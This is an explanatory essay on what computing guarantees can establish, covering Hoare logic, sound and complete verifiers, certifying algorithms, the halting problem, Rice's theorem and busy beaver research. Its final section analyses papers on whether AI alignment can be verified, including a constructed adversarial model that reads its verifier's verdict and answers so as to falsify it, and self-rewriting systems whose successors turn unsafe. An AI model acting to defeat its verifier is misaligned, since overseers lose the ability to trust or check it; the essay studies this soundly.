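# What computing systems can and cannot guarantee: undecidability, rounding error and optimality gaps

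## What a guarantee says and how it is checked

A guarantee about a computing system is a claim that the system will behave in a stated way across a stated range of cases, including those nobody has tried. Such claims fail for three main reasons. For some kinds of claim, no algorithm can check every instance. Machines compute with rounded numbers, so an argument about exact numbers may not apply to them. And a system that is supposed to choose well may return an answer that is an unknown distance from the best one.

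People have tried to prove programs correct for about as long as computers have existed. In 1949 Alan Turing asked a conference in Cambridge how one can check a routine "in the sense of making sure that it is right". His answer, as Apt and Olderog (2019) recount in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*, was that the programmer should write down assertions that a checker can examine one by one and that together imply the whole program is correct. The programmer should also name a quantity that keeps decreasing and reaches zero when the machine stops. Program proofs still use both ideas.

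### A program for two generators

Suppose a town draws its electricity from two generators, A and B. Delivering a megawatts from A costs 0.1a² euros an hour, and delivering b megawatts from B costs 0.2b². A *program*, which is a finite text of instructions, divides the demand between them. Its *input*, the data it receives for one run, consists of the demand d and a step s, both in megawatts. The program starts with the whole load on A. It repeatedly moves s megawatts from A to B, as long as A carries at least s megawatts and the move would not raise the total cost. Then it returns the two loads. On the input d = 90, s = 10, the loads go from 90 and 0 to 80 and 10, then 70 and 20, then 60 and 30. The program stops there because another move would raise the cost from 540 to 570 euros an hour.

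A *specification* is a precise statement of what a program must or must not do, such as "for every demand of zero or more and every step above zero, the two loads add up to the demand". In 1969 Tony Hoare gave specifications a form that is still standard. In this form, if a *precondition* holds before the program starts, a *postcondition* must hold when it has finished.

Hoare's own example shows why such a claim must be read carefully. His program divides x by y through repeated subtraction. It starts with the remainder r equal to x and the quotient q equal to 0. While y ≤ r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The equation x = r + y·q is true at the start and every pass preserves it, so it is true at the end. Hoare's proof put no condition on y, but when y = 0 the loop subtracts nothing and runs forever, as Apt and Olderog note.

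The proof is valid, but it establishes only *partial correctness*, which means that if the program finishes, the result is right. *Total correctness* also means that the program does finish. Proving this requires the condition y > 0 and a quantity, here r, that decreases with every pass and cannot fall below zero.

### Verifiers, and what sound and complete mean

A *verifier* is a procedure that takes a program and a specification and returns yes, no or unknown. An example is a tool that takes the generator program and the sentence about the two loads, and returns yes.

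A verifier is *sound* if every yes it gives is correct. It is *complete* if it answers yes whenever the specification holds. For example, suppose a tool certifies that a program will finish only if its code contains no loops or recursive calls. The tool is sound, but it is incomplete because it does not certify the many programs that have loops and still finish.

It is easy to build a verifier that is sound, meaning it misses no errors, or one that is complete, meaning it raises no false alarms. In Communications of the ACM, Bertrand Meyer compares verifiers with a bank's fraud department. A bank that refuses every card payment lets no fraud through, and one that accepts every payment never turns an honest customer away. Rice's theorem shows that no verifier that always stops can be both sound and complete for every program, at least for the interesting properties. Meyer would give up some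 completeness first, since a false alarm does less damage than a missed error, but he adds that in practice people soon abandon a tool that raises many false alarms.

Soundness and completeness also depend on the specification, so a claim that a tool is sound should state what it is sound for. In Meyer's example, an analyzer wrongly labels a piece of code as dead, meaning that no run ever executes it, when the code is reachable. In a tool that warns programmers about bad style, this mistake is a false alarm and so a failure of completeness. In a compiler that deletes dead code, the same mistake removes code the program needs and so is a failure of soundness.

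### One run, one program, every program

Consider three statements about finishing:

- On the input d = 90, s = 10, the generator program finished.
- The generator program finishes on every input with s above zero.
- One method can tell, for any program and any input, whether the program finishes.

Anyone can check the claim about the single run by running the program. The claim about all inputs needs an argument, because two 64-bit numbers can form about 10³⁸ pairs, too many to try. Every pass takes s megawatts from A, and A's load never drops below zero, so the program makes at most d/s passes. The claim about every program is false. Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists, so computer scientists call the question *undecidable*.

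Many errors about guarantees come from confusing a claim about one program with a claim about every program. Turing's result that termination is undecidable excludes a general analyzer that is right about all programs, but an analyzer can still give right answers, in finite time, about given programs. Existing tools do so for very large classes of programs, particularly when programmers help by supplying the decreasing quantity. An appendix to Meyer's article in Communications of the ACM argues against the mistaken conclusion that, because termination is undecidable, nobody can prove that a given controller always finishes its work.

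A tool may determine whether each of ten thousand programs terminates and still answer "unknown" on the next one, and no amount of engineering will eliminate every such case. A proof that the tool is sound still covers every program, because the tool can answer "unknown" instead of giving an unproven answer.

Another mistake is to conclude from a few test runs that a program works on all inputs. *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), a case study in which an AI assistant generated online-banking code from a specification, used assertions that check the program while it runs. These assertions catch a violation only on paths that some run takes. Testing before release did not reveal a fault in one version of the Pentium processor, which divided some numbers incorrectly because a hardware lookup table was incomplete.

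### Three questions that need different evidence

The generator program does not always finish. If an operator enters a step s of zero, the program moves nothing, the cost does not rise, and the loop never ends. One such input is enough to refute the claim that the program always finishes. Proving that it finishes requires the precondition s > 0 and the fact that the load on A decreases.

*Does its rounded arithmetic keep supply equal to demand?* With exact numbers, the proof works like Hoare's. Each move gives B what it takes from A, so the sum never changes. A binary machine cannot store a step of 0.1 exactly, and it rounds after each addition and subtraction, so the sum of the two loads can drift away from the demand. The proof for exact numbers does not cover the size of that drift, so one also needs a bound on the accumulated rounding error, worked out for a particular number format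 and number of moves.

The program does not always choose the cheapest split. For a demand of 100 and a step of 10, it stops at 70 and 30, although 67 and 33 would cost less. One cheaper split is enough to show that the chosen split is not the cheapest. Confirming that a split is the cheapest, say for the loads of 60 and 30, is harder because the evidence must cover every split the program did not choose. This requires a lower limit on the cost and an argument that no split can go below it. Neither the proof that the program finishes nor a bound on its rounding error helps with this, so a program could have both and still waste money every hour.

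### Certificates

A program can sometimes deliver its answer with a *certificate*, which is data that lets a simpler procedure, the checker, confirm that the answer is right. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) gives the greatest common divisor as an elementary case. Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 21 and 15 is 3, and supplies −2 and 3 as the certificate. Without knowing how the program found its answer, the user can check that 3 divides both 21 and 15, and that −2·21 + 3·15 = 3. Any common divisor of 21 and 15 must divide the left-hand side of that equation, and therefore 3, so none can be larger than 3.

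The method also works for claims that an answer is the best possible, and it is more useful there. A *matching* in a network is a set of links no two of which share an endpoint, and finding the largest one takes a complicated algorithm. Along with the matching, a program can return a number for each node to show that no larger matching exists. In an example from McConnell and colleagues, the matching has five links, and every link in the network either touches one of four nodes labeled 1 or joins two of three nodes labeled 2. Because links in a matching share no endpoints, a matching can contain at most four links of the first kind and one of the second, so none has more than five. The labels serve the same purpose as a lower limit on cost would for the generators.

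Certificates became a design principle after a program in the software library LEDA gave a wrong answer. The program, added in 1991, tested whether a graph is planar, meaning that it can be drawn without crossing lines. In 1993 a researcher sent the library's developers a planar drawing of a graph that the program had declared non-planar. The algorithm was known to be correct, but the programmer had made a mistake in implementing it. Because the program answered only "no", users had nothing to inspect.

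A certificate shows that one output is correct, but not that the program will finish or give a correct output on its next run. This is enough for many purposes, because a user who always runs the checker may get no answer but will not accept a wrong one if the checker is sound.

A *solver* is a program that searches for values satisfying a list of logical conditions. Philipp (2026) argues in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* that a solver's negative answers need certificates most. Anyone can check the values a solver finds by substituting them into the conditions. But if it reports "unsatisfiable", which in a security analysis may mean that no attack exists, there is nothing to check unless the report comes with a proof.

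For example, such a proof can show that these four conditions on two yes-or-no variables cannot all hold: "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y", "not x or not y". If x is false, "x or y" forces y to be true, which breaks "x or not y". If x is true, "not x or y" forces y to be true, which breaks "not x or not y". A certificate lists these steps and the conditions each one uses, so the checker does not have to search. Solvers' answers do need checking. Philipp reports that established solvers, including z3 and clasp, wrongly returned "unsatisfiable" in some cases, and that three proof checkers also had soundness defects.

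### The parts of a complete guarantee

A guarantee that someone else can judge names six things. For the generator program they could read as follows.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| System | this source text, built with a named compiler for a named processor |
| Property | the program finishes, and the loads are not negative and add up to the demand |
| Set of inputs | whole-number demands from 0 to 150 megawatts and whole-number steps from 1 to 10 |
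| Arithmetic | 64-bit binary floating point, which stores whole numbers of this size exactly |
| Assumptions about the world | the meter reports the true demand, and both generators deliver the load assigned to them |
| Strength | proof, without margin or exceptions |

The rows depend on each other. If the operator may also enter steps of 0.1 megawatts, the loads are no longer exact, and the strength of the guarantee must be reduced from "equal to the demand" to "within a stated distance of the demand".

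The system is the part of a guarantee that people most often leave vague. A proof may concern a design, the source code written from it, or the machine code that a processor executes. The proofs in *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* concern the specification, and nobody proved that the generated code follows it. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) proves properties of the source code of security software that AI agents wrote in the language SPARK. An unverified compiler then translates that code, and an error in the translation would void the guarantee for the machine code. The developers of seL4, a microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system), have closed this gap on some processors by using an automatic tool to verify the compiler's output.

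Even then, assumptions remain, and seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists them. The proof assumes that about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel are correct, and that the hardware works as its formal model predicts. It also assumes that devices that write to memory on their own do not overwrite the kernel. The proof that secrets do not leak covers only the channels in the model, which do not include timing. No proof covers a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory. The list is a strength of the work because it shows readers where to look for trouble, but no such list can be empty, since some assumptions always concern the physical world.

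A proof can also be correct when the specification is wrong. *The Prover Is the Judge* relies on human review to guard against this. No verifier can replace that review, because a verifier compares a program with its specification and cannot check whether the specification matches what people meant.

For systems that act in the world through learned behavior, the assumptions become a separate component of the guarantee. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines such a guarantee by three elements: a specification, a verifier, and a *world model*, which describes how the system's environment responds to what the system does. The world model should cover every future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, should include too much rather than too little. The guarantee may be a proof, a bound on a probability, or a result that holds only asymptotically. For example, "the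 chance of a blackout this year is below one in ten thousand, given this model of demand" is a valid guarantee, but a weaker one than "no blackout can occur, given this model of demand". Either may be worthless if the model of demand is poor.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that formal verification can provide a 100 percent guarantee under specified assumptions. It also states that the methods available at the time could not give strong assurance about the behavior of the most advanced AI systems.

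Philipp offers a wording that others could copy. If his system reports a property as certified, the property holds for the input as a trusted component reads it, relative to a specification that reviewers have approved and frozen. This guarantee relies only on what a published list names as trusted. If the system reports "not certified", that result implies nothing about whether the property holds. The checkers may reject a correct certificate, which leaves the user without an answer but doesn't make them accept a false one.

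## Finding out whether a general checker can exist

A short argument proves that the generator program finishes for every step above zero. Such arguments would be unnecessary if we had a *general checker*, a verifier that takes any program, always stops, and correctly answers yes or no, never "unknown". A question that has a general checker is *decidable*. It is worth finding out whether a specification raises a decidable question before trying to build a general checker for it.

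### Turing machines

A proof that no program can do a certain job requires a definition of a program. The usual one is the *Turing machine*. It has a finite number of states and an endless tape divided into cells, each holding a symbol, usually 0 or 1. At every step the machine reads the symbol in one cell. A fixed table then determines, from that symbol and the current state, which symbol the machine writes, whether it moves one cell left or right, and which state it enters. The machine stops when it enters a halt state.

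Given enough memory, the common programming languages can compute exactly what Turing machines can, so a proof about what one can compute also holds for the others. The proofs below use two more facts. A program is text, so another program can take it as input, and a single program, called an interpreter, can run any other program from its text.

### Why no program can decide halting

The *halting problem* asks whether a given program stops on a given input. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, set out the standard proof that it is undecidable:

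1. Suppose there is a general checker H. It takes a program p and an input x, always stops, and returns "yes" if p stops on x and "no" if p runs forever.
2. Use H to build a new program Q. Q takes a program p and runs H on p, with p's own text as the input. If H returns "yes", Q enters an endless loop. If H returns "no", Q stops.
3. Run Q on its own text. If H returns "yes" for this case, Q loops forever, so "yes" was wrong. If H returns "no", Q stops, so "no" was wrong.

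H has to return one of the two answers, so it is wrong about Q, and no such H exists. The proof assumes nothing about how H works, so it also covers checkers that nobody has invented yet.

Programmers routinely run a program on its own text when they use a compiler to compile its own source code.

A verifier that may answer "unknown" avoids the contradiction but cannot settle every case. Let V be a verifier that always stops and never gives a false "yes" or "no". Build Q from V as before, but let Q stop whenever V returns anything other than "yes". V cannot answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether Q stops on its own text, because Q would make either answer false. V therefore returns "unknown", and Q stops. So every verifier of this kind fails to recognize at least one program that stops, and anyone who has the verifier's text can write that program.

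### What Turing proved in 1936

Hamkins and Nenu point out that Turing's 1936 paper, which textbooks usually credit for this theorem, contains neither the halting problem nor the proof above. The word "halt" does not appear in the paper. Turing's machines were supposed to run forever, writing the digits of a real number, and he called a machine *circle-free* if it writes infinitely many digits.

His main result is that no program can determine which machines are circle-free. If one could, another program could list all the circle-free machines and write a sequence of binary digits whose nth digit differs from the nth digit of the nth machine's output. That program would itself be circle-free and so belong on the list, but its output would differ from that of every machine on the list.

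Turing derived from this that no program can tell whether a given machine will ever print a given symbol, such as 0. He then used this result to show that no method can determine whether a given formula of first-order logic is provable. The mathematicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had posed the problem of finding such a method, known as the *Entscheidungsproblem*.

The printing problem and the halting problem are nearly the same. We can turn a question about halting into one about printing by changing the program so that it prints a special symbol just before it stops. We can go the other way by changing the program so that it stops when it prints the symbol and runs forever otherwise. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument about stopping in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem the "halting problem" later that decade. Davis posed it separately for each machine,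 whereas in the modern version a single method must handle every program and every input. Hamkins and Nenu conclude that it is reasonable to credit Turing with the theorem, as long as nobody claims that it appears in his paper.

The printing problem is the more useful of the two for someone who has to give a guarantee, because "this program never outputs X" is a common kind of specification. Turing's result already rules out a general checker for it.

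### What running a program can settle

If a program outputs X on some input, an observer who runs it on that input will eventually see X. An observer who doesn't know which input to try can run the program for one step on the first input, then for two steps on each of the first two inputs, then for three steps on each of the first three, and so on. This search reaches every step of every run, so a run that never ends can't block it. Whether a program ever outputs X is therefore *semi-decidable*, which means that an algorithm can confirm every "yes" in finite time but may run forever when the answer is "no".

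No algorithm can confirm, in finite time, every true claim that a program never outputs X. If one could, we could run it alongside the search for a violation. One of the two would always succeed, so together they would decide the printing problem, which is impossible. Testing can therefore refute a claim that a program never does something, but any given method will fail to confirm the claim for some programs that satisfy it.

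An observer who keeps a record of a program's run can detect when it starts to repeat itself. If the machine returns to exactly the same state, with the same tape and the same position on the tape, it will repeat the same steps forever. Hamkins and Nenu observe that the hard cases are programs that run forever without repeating, such as a search through larger and larger numbers for something that does not exist.

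Some specifications are harder to check than "never outputs X". For example, checking that "the server will keep sending replies forever" is Turing's circle-free problem in another form. Watching the server cannot settle the question, because it may reply after a long silence or stop after a million replies. Hamkins and Nenu explain that this problem is strictly harder than the halting problem. Even someone who could look up the answer to every halting question would have no general method for solving it.

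### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 doctoral dissertation extended the results on halting and printing to a broad class of properties. His theorem concerns *semantic* properties, which depend only on what a program computes. If two programs give the same result on every input, counting "runs forever" as a result, then both have the property or both lack it. For example, "returns the square of its input" is semantic, but "contains fewer than 100 lines" is not. A property is *non-trivial* if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. Rice proved that for every non-trivial semantic property, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it has the property.

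The proof is a *reduction*. It turns every halting question into a question about the property, so a checker for the property would also decide halting. Let a be any program, i any input, and N a program that runs forever on every input. The construction depends on whether N has the property.

Suppose N lacks it, as with "returns the square of its input". Choose a program b that has the property, here one that squares numbers. Then write a new program t that does the following with its input j:

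1. Run a on i and ignore the result.
2. Run b on j and return the result.

We give the text of t to the supposed checker for squaring programs, without running t. If a stops on i, then t returns what b returns on every input, so t has the property. If a runs forever on i, then t never reaches its second line, so it computes the same as N and lacks the property. We could therefore use the checker to find out whether a stops on i. No program can do that in every case, so the checker cannot exist.

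Now suppose N has the property. "Never outputs X" is an example, since a program that runs forever without output never outputs X. The same construction fails here because, if b also never outputs X, then t never outputs X whether or not a stops, and the checker would return "yes" in both cases.

The remedy is to apply the reduction to the *complement*, the property of outputting X on at least one input, which N lacks. Let b be a program that outputs X on every input. Then t outputs X exactly when a stops on i. If the checker for "never outputs X" returned "no" for t, that would mean a stops on i, and "yes" would mean a runs forever. Swapping the answers of a checker for a property gives a checker for its complement, so the theorem holds for both.

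If N has the property, no algorithm can confirm every true case of it, because such an algorithm could be used to confirm every true case of running forever, which is impossible. This applies to every semantic specification that a program can satisfy by never finishing, including all those of the form "never outputs X". A sound verifier for such a specification must fail to confirm some correct programs, even with unlimited time.

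### A test for a new question

Four questions show whether Rice's theorem applies to a proposed check:

- Is the property semantic, so that two programs with the same results must agree on it?
- Is it non-trivial?
- Must the checker accept every program, without restrictions on how people write them?
- Is the memory of the programs unbounded?

If all four answers are yes, no general checker exists. If any answer is no, the theorem does not apply, but the question may still be undecidable.

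| Question | Result of the test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Does the program stop within 1,000 steps on the input 7? | Not semantic, because a fast and a slow program can return the same results | Decidable: run it for 1,000 steps |
| Could a program in some other general-purpose language return the same results? | Trivial, because this is true of every program | Decidable: the answer is always yes |
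| Does the program output X on any input? | Four times yes | Undecidable, though running the program can confirm a yes |
| Does it output X on any input, if every loop fixes its number of passes before it starts? | Restricted class of programs | Still undecidable |
| Does a controller with 16 bits of memory ever output X? | Bounded memory | Decidable: it has at most 65,536 states |

The question in the fourth row is undecidable even though it covers only programs whose loops all fix their number of passes in advance. Without recursion or other ways to repeat, such programs always finish, so the halting question has the same answer for all of them. For any program a and input i, we can write a program that receives a number n, runs a on i for n steps, and outputs X if a has stopped by then. Its loop makes n passes, so it obeys the restriction. It outputs X for some n exactly when a stops on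 i, so a checker for the fourth question would decide halting.

A question about the text of a program can also be undecidable. "Does any run reach line 40?" is not a semantic question, because rearranging the lines can change the answer without changing the program's results. But if the first 39 lines hold an arbitrary program, and line 40 runs if and only if that program finishes, then the question is whether that program ever halts. This is why no compiler can find all the dead code in every program.

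### Why finite memory seldom helps

Every real computer has finite memory, so strictly speaking the proof above does not apply to it. Suppose a machine has n bits of memory, counting its registers and its current position in the program. Its state is the content of these bits, so it has at most 2ⁿ possible states. If the machine receives no outside input, each state determines the next. A machine that has run for 2ⁿ steps without halting must therefore have repeated a state, and it will cycle through the same states forever. Running the machine for 2ⁿ steps is therefore enough to decide whether it halts.

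With 16 bits this takes 65,536 steps, which a computer performing a billion steps a second finishes in a fraction of a second. The same computer needs about 585 years for 64 bits and about 40 trillion years for 100 bits. For one kilobyte, or 8,192 bits, the number of steps has 2,467 digits. The checker also needs more memory than the machine it examines, because it must store that machine's state and count up to 2ⁿ.

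If input can come from outside, the checker has to consider every possible input in every state. The number of cases is larger but still finite, and the result no longer holds once somebody connects another disk.

Knowing whether a program halts is not always useful. A program that counts through all the values of a 100-bit number and then stops does halt, but only after far longer than a human lifetime. A useful specification for a real controller usually sets a deadline.

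Checking every state works for small devices. For larger ones, a guarantee depends on some regularity in the particular program, and no single method will find that regularity in every program, as one would expect from the theorem about unbounded memory.

### How the difficulty grows with the machine

Undecidability is a statement about infinitely many programs, and it leaves open how large a program must be before it is hard to tell whether it stops. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó devised a way to measure this, the *busy beaver number* BB(n). It is the largest number of steps made by any Turing machine with n states and two symbols that starts on a tape full of zeros and eventually stops.

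Anyone who knew BB(n) could decide whether any n-state machine halts on a blank tape by running it for BB(n) + 1 steps, because a machine that is still running by then will never stop. An algorithm that computed BB(n) for every n would therefore decide the halting problem for blank tapes. That problem is also undecidable, because a machine can first write any desired input on the tape. So no such algorithm exists, and people have to work out the values one at a time. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

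The fifth Busy Beaver value is 47,176,870. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after that many steps, but nobody could prove that no other five-state machine runs longer before stopping. A year later Allen Brady, who had proved the value for four states, predicted that nobody ever would. In 2024 an online collaboration, most of whose contributors had no academic post, released a proof written for Coq, a *proof assistant*, which is a program that checks every step of a formal proof. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof.

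The proof first cuts the number of machines from about 16.7 trillion to 181,385,789 by leaving out redundant ones, then settles whether each remaining machine stops. The machines that stop were easy, because a computer can run 47 million steps in moments. For the others, the collaboration wrote *deciders*, algorithms that each prove that a large family of machines runs forever. Most deciders look for a set of situations that contains the machine's starting point, contains no situation in which it stops, and has no step leading out of it. Hoare's equation x = r + y·q similarly stays true after every pass through the loop in his division program.

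None of the deciders could settle thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them enters a repeating loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, so nobody could have found the loop by running it. The Coq proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long. According to *TMBR* (2026), BusyBeaverWiki's monthly bulletin of this research community, a contributor used the AI system Claude to translate nearly all of the proof into a second proof assistant, Lean, and the translation was complete on 25 July 2026.

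Nobody knows BB(6). The best lower limit, from a machine found in June 2025, is too large for ordinary notation, but three towers of powers (10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10 and so on) can describe it. The first tower is a little more than eight tens high, the second has as many tens as the value of the first, and the third has as many tens as the value of the second. The machine runs for more steps than the value of the third tower before stopping. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* also counts 608 machines still undecided on 30 October 2026, counting equivalent machines as one.

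One of these, which the researchers call Antihydra, shows what stands in the way. Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026), in *At the Limits of Computability*, write its behavior as arithmetic on two numbers, a and b, which start at 0 and 4:

- If b is even, add 2 to a and replace b with 3b/2 + 2.
- If b is odd and a is above zero, subtract 1 from a and replace b with (3b + 3)/2.
- If b is odd and a is zero, stop.

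The pairs begin (0, 4), (2, 8), (4, 14), (6, 23), (5, 36), (7, 56). If b were odd or even at random with equal probability, a would rise by half a unit per round on average and soon be too large ever to return to zero. Antihydra therefore almost certainly runs forever, but this argument treats a deterministic process as random, and nobody has a proof.

The rules resemble the Collatz problem, an unsolved question about halving even numbers and replacing each odd number x with 3x + 1. John Conway showed in 1972 that no algorithm can decide a general class of such questions, but this doesn't show that Antihydra itself is beyond proof. Dos Santos and colleagues, who used an AI system at Google DeepMind, translated eleven more six-state machines into arithmetic of this kind and checked the translations in Lean. No one yet knows whether any of the eleven stops.

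Somewhat larger machines can encode famous problems directly. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Blanchard and colleagues report that a machine with 25 states tests these even numbers in turn and stops if it finds a counterexample. Proving the value of BB(25) would therefore require settling Goldbach's conjecture.

### Machines that set theory cannot settle

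If a machine stops, the record of its steps proves that it does. Hamkins and Nenu note that such a record can be expressed and verified even in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. If a machine runs forever, there may be no proof that it does, and this is how the halting problem leads to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems.

Let T be any system of axioms whose proofs a program can list one by one, and suppose that T can verify the record of any run and proves nothing false about machines. If T could prove that each machine that runs forever never stops, we could decide whether any given machine halts. We would run the machine while listing the proofs of T, and wait until either the machine stopped or a proof appeared that it never will. No general method for deciding this exists, so at least one machine runs forever without T being able to prove it.

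We can even describe such a machine. bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* considers machines that search the theorems of T. Let M be a machine that lists these theorems and stops if it finds the statement "M never stops". (A program can have access to its own text, so M can check for a statement about itself.) If M stopped, T would have proved something false, and we assumed it doesn't. So M never stops, but T cannot prove this, because M would then find the proof and stop. This is Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, with a program in place of his sentence about provability.

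Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. One such system is Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), a standard foundation for mathematics. We can build a machine that lists all the proofs in ZF and stops if it finds a contradiction, such as a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZF cannot prove that it does, because that would amount to ZF proving its own consistency.

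ZF also cannot prove the value of BB(n), where n is the number of states in the machine, even though BB(n) is a definite whole number. If ZF could prove that BB(n) equals some number b, it could also prove that the machine is still running after b steps and therefore never stops, but ZF cannot prove that the machine never stops.

The record for the smallest such machine has fallen quickly. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists machines of 7,910 states in May 2016, 748 later that month, and 432 in August 2025. Four more records, of 335, 254, 230 and 215 states, followed between 11 and 21 October 2026. The last three come with proofs for Rocq (formerly Coq), and their discoverers used AI systems to find or formalize them. ZF can prove the value for five states, so the smallest number of states for which it cannot is from 6 to 215. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has conjectured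 that it is at most 20.

Even when ZF cannot prove the value of a busy beaver number, it can still be possible to prove whether a particular machine of that size stops. ZF cannot prove the value of BB(744), for example. Blanchard and colleagues mention a 744-state machine that stops only if the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is false. Infobae's *Un matemático de Anthropic usó Claude para demostrar la hipótesis de Riemann* (2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with Claude and written in Lean. The organizations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the result a day later, after several programs had independently checked the code. The proof implies that the 744-state machine will never stop.

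## What undecidability shows about AI systems

An AI system is a program, so Rice's theorem also rules out a general checker for what AI systems do. Several papers conclude that nobody can prove an AI system *aligned*, meaning that it does what people intend. Whether this follows depends on which systems the checker must handle, what it may inspect, and whether real AI systems are the kind of machine the theorems describe.

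### A judge for every answer

Melo, Máximo and colleagues set out the argument in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), and published a revised version a year later as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They set aside the problem of stating what people want and assume a *judge*, a program that approves or rejects any pair of input and output. The judge rejects at least one pair, and for every input it approves at least one output. A model is aligned if the judge approves its output on every input. A verifier would take the text of any model and any judge and report whether the model is aligned.

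The refutation uses an adversarial model that works like the program Q in the halting proof. The model runs the verifier on its own text. If the verdict is "aligned", the model returns an output that the judge rejects. If the verdict is "misaligned", the model has to return an acceptable output on every input to make the verdict false, which it can do by trying outputs until the judge approves one. Alfonseca and colleagues had used a similar reduction in 2021 for the question of whether a program would harm people.

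Melo and colleagues also reduce the halting problem to alignment directly. They construct a new model that first runs some program a and gives approved answers only if a stops. If a runs forever, the model never answers, and the proof counts it as misaligned. But if "aligned" means that a model never gives a rejected answer, a silent model is aligned, and the proof has to start from the complement of the halting problem, as it did for "never outputs X". Alignment is undecidable under both definitions. Under the second, one rejected answer refutes any false claim of alignment. The problem is strictly harder when silence counts as failure, like Turing's circle-free problem.

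Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build alignment in by starting with a finite set of components proven to have the property and combining them only through operations proven to preserve it. The logic is sound, but their examples cover only simple properties. Each layer of a neural network finishes in a fixed time, so a stack of layers does too, and a final step can force a confidence value to lie between 0 and 1. They offer no such components for a judge that represents human values, only a filter that replaces rejected outputs. The theorem also doesn't favor building alignment in over checking for it afterwards, because it rules out a checker for arbitrary models but doesn't rule out a proof about one trained model.

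They also claim that once a system is certain to halt, its other properties become decidable. This is true if the number of possible inputs is finite, since a checker could in principle try them all, though even for 28-by-28-pixel grayscale images, at 8 bits per pixel, that number has 1,889 digits. The claim is false for inputs of unlimited length. The programs discussed earlier, whose loops fix their number of passes in advance, always halt, yet some of their other properties are undecidable.

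One proposal for making a system halt is to give it a utility function equal to its reward minus a penalty that grows with time until stopping is always better. This guarantees halting only if the system maximizes that function, so the proposal assumes an answer to the original question of whether a system pursues the objective it was given.

### What the verifier may look at

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) argues that no verifier of alignment can be sound, complete and *tractable* at once, where tractable means that its running time is at most a fixed power of the system's size. Any two of the three are possible. For example, a verifier that calls every system aligned is complete and tractable but unsound.

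Agarwal supports this trilemma with two theorems. One, the "semantic barrier", is that a sound and complete verifier can't be tractable. For systems that can run any program, this follows from Rice's theorem. For feedforward networks, which pass data through a fixed series of layers, it follows from the NP-completeness of network verification, assuming, as most computer scientists do, that NP-complete problems have no fast general algorithm.

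According to the "statistical barrier", a sound and tractable verifier can't be complete, because it has time to try only finitely many inputs. Agarwal illustrates this with a system that has one parameter θ between 0 and 1. The system takes a number x from the same range and returns 1 if x is greater than θ, and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if it returns 1 on at least 95 percent of the range, which means θ is at most 0.05. The systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so a verifier that tries no input there must give both the same verdict. If it tries only 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, every system with θ below 0.1 returns 1 each time. Some of those systems are misaligned, so a sound verifier has to reject them all, including every aligned one.

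This argument works only if the verifier sees nothing but outputs. But under Agarwal's definition the verifier has access to the whole system, and one that reads θ and compares it with 0.05 is sound, complete and very fast. Even a verifier that sees only outputs can judge every system correctly, except when θ is exactly 0.05, by testing the input 0.05. If the system returns 1, θ is below 0.05 and the verifier can accept it. If the system returns 0, θ is at least 0.05, so rejecting it is a mistake only at that one value. Agarwal derives a minimum for the share of aligned systems that any output-only verifier rejects, but the derivation sets the limit for θ after the verifier has chosen its inputs.

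If NP-complete problems had fast algorithms, a verifier could read a feedforward network's parameters and quickly decide the specifications that the semantic barrier concerns. It would then have all three properties, contrary to Agarwal's claim that the statistical barrier would remain. The trilemma still holds because the semantic barrier is enough to establish it.

The paper's experiment supports the same conclusion. Agarwal trained a small network with two inputs to return at least 0.5 whenever both inputs lie between 0.5 and 1. The verifier used the network's parameters to compute a range containing every output for a whole box of inputs, so one calculation covered infinitely many inputs. It certified boxes covering up to 49 percent of the region and was inconclusive at 64 percent or more. Agarwal interprets this as the gap predicted by the statistical barrier, but the verifier did no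 sampling. Its computed ranges may have been too wide. The network was also right on only 95 percent of a grid of test points, so the specification may have been false for the larger boxes, in which case the verifier was correct not to certify them.

The statistical barrier does apply to evaluations that look only at outputs, as most safety tests of language models do. Agarwal cites OpenAI's 2023 figure that GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content. OpenAI measured this on its own set of prompts, so the figure doesn't guarantee how the model will respond to others. Agarwal recommends that every safety claim state which of the three properties it gives up and which inputs it covers.

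### Systems that rewrite themselves

A proof about today's version of a program may not hold for tomorrow's. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, studies a rule that turns every program into a successor, under these assumptions:

- The successor's behavior depends only on the current program's behavior, whatever its text looks like.
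- A program that never answers is unsafe, and so is its successor.
- At least one safe program has an unsafe successor.

For example, suppose a program is safe if it returns a non-negative integer on every input, and its successor adds 2 to every even answer and replaces every odd answer with −1. A program that always returns 0 and one that always returns 1 are both safe, but only the first has a safe successor.

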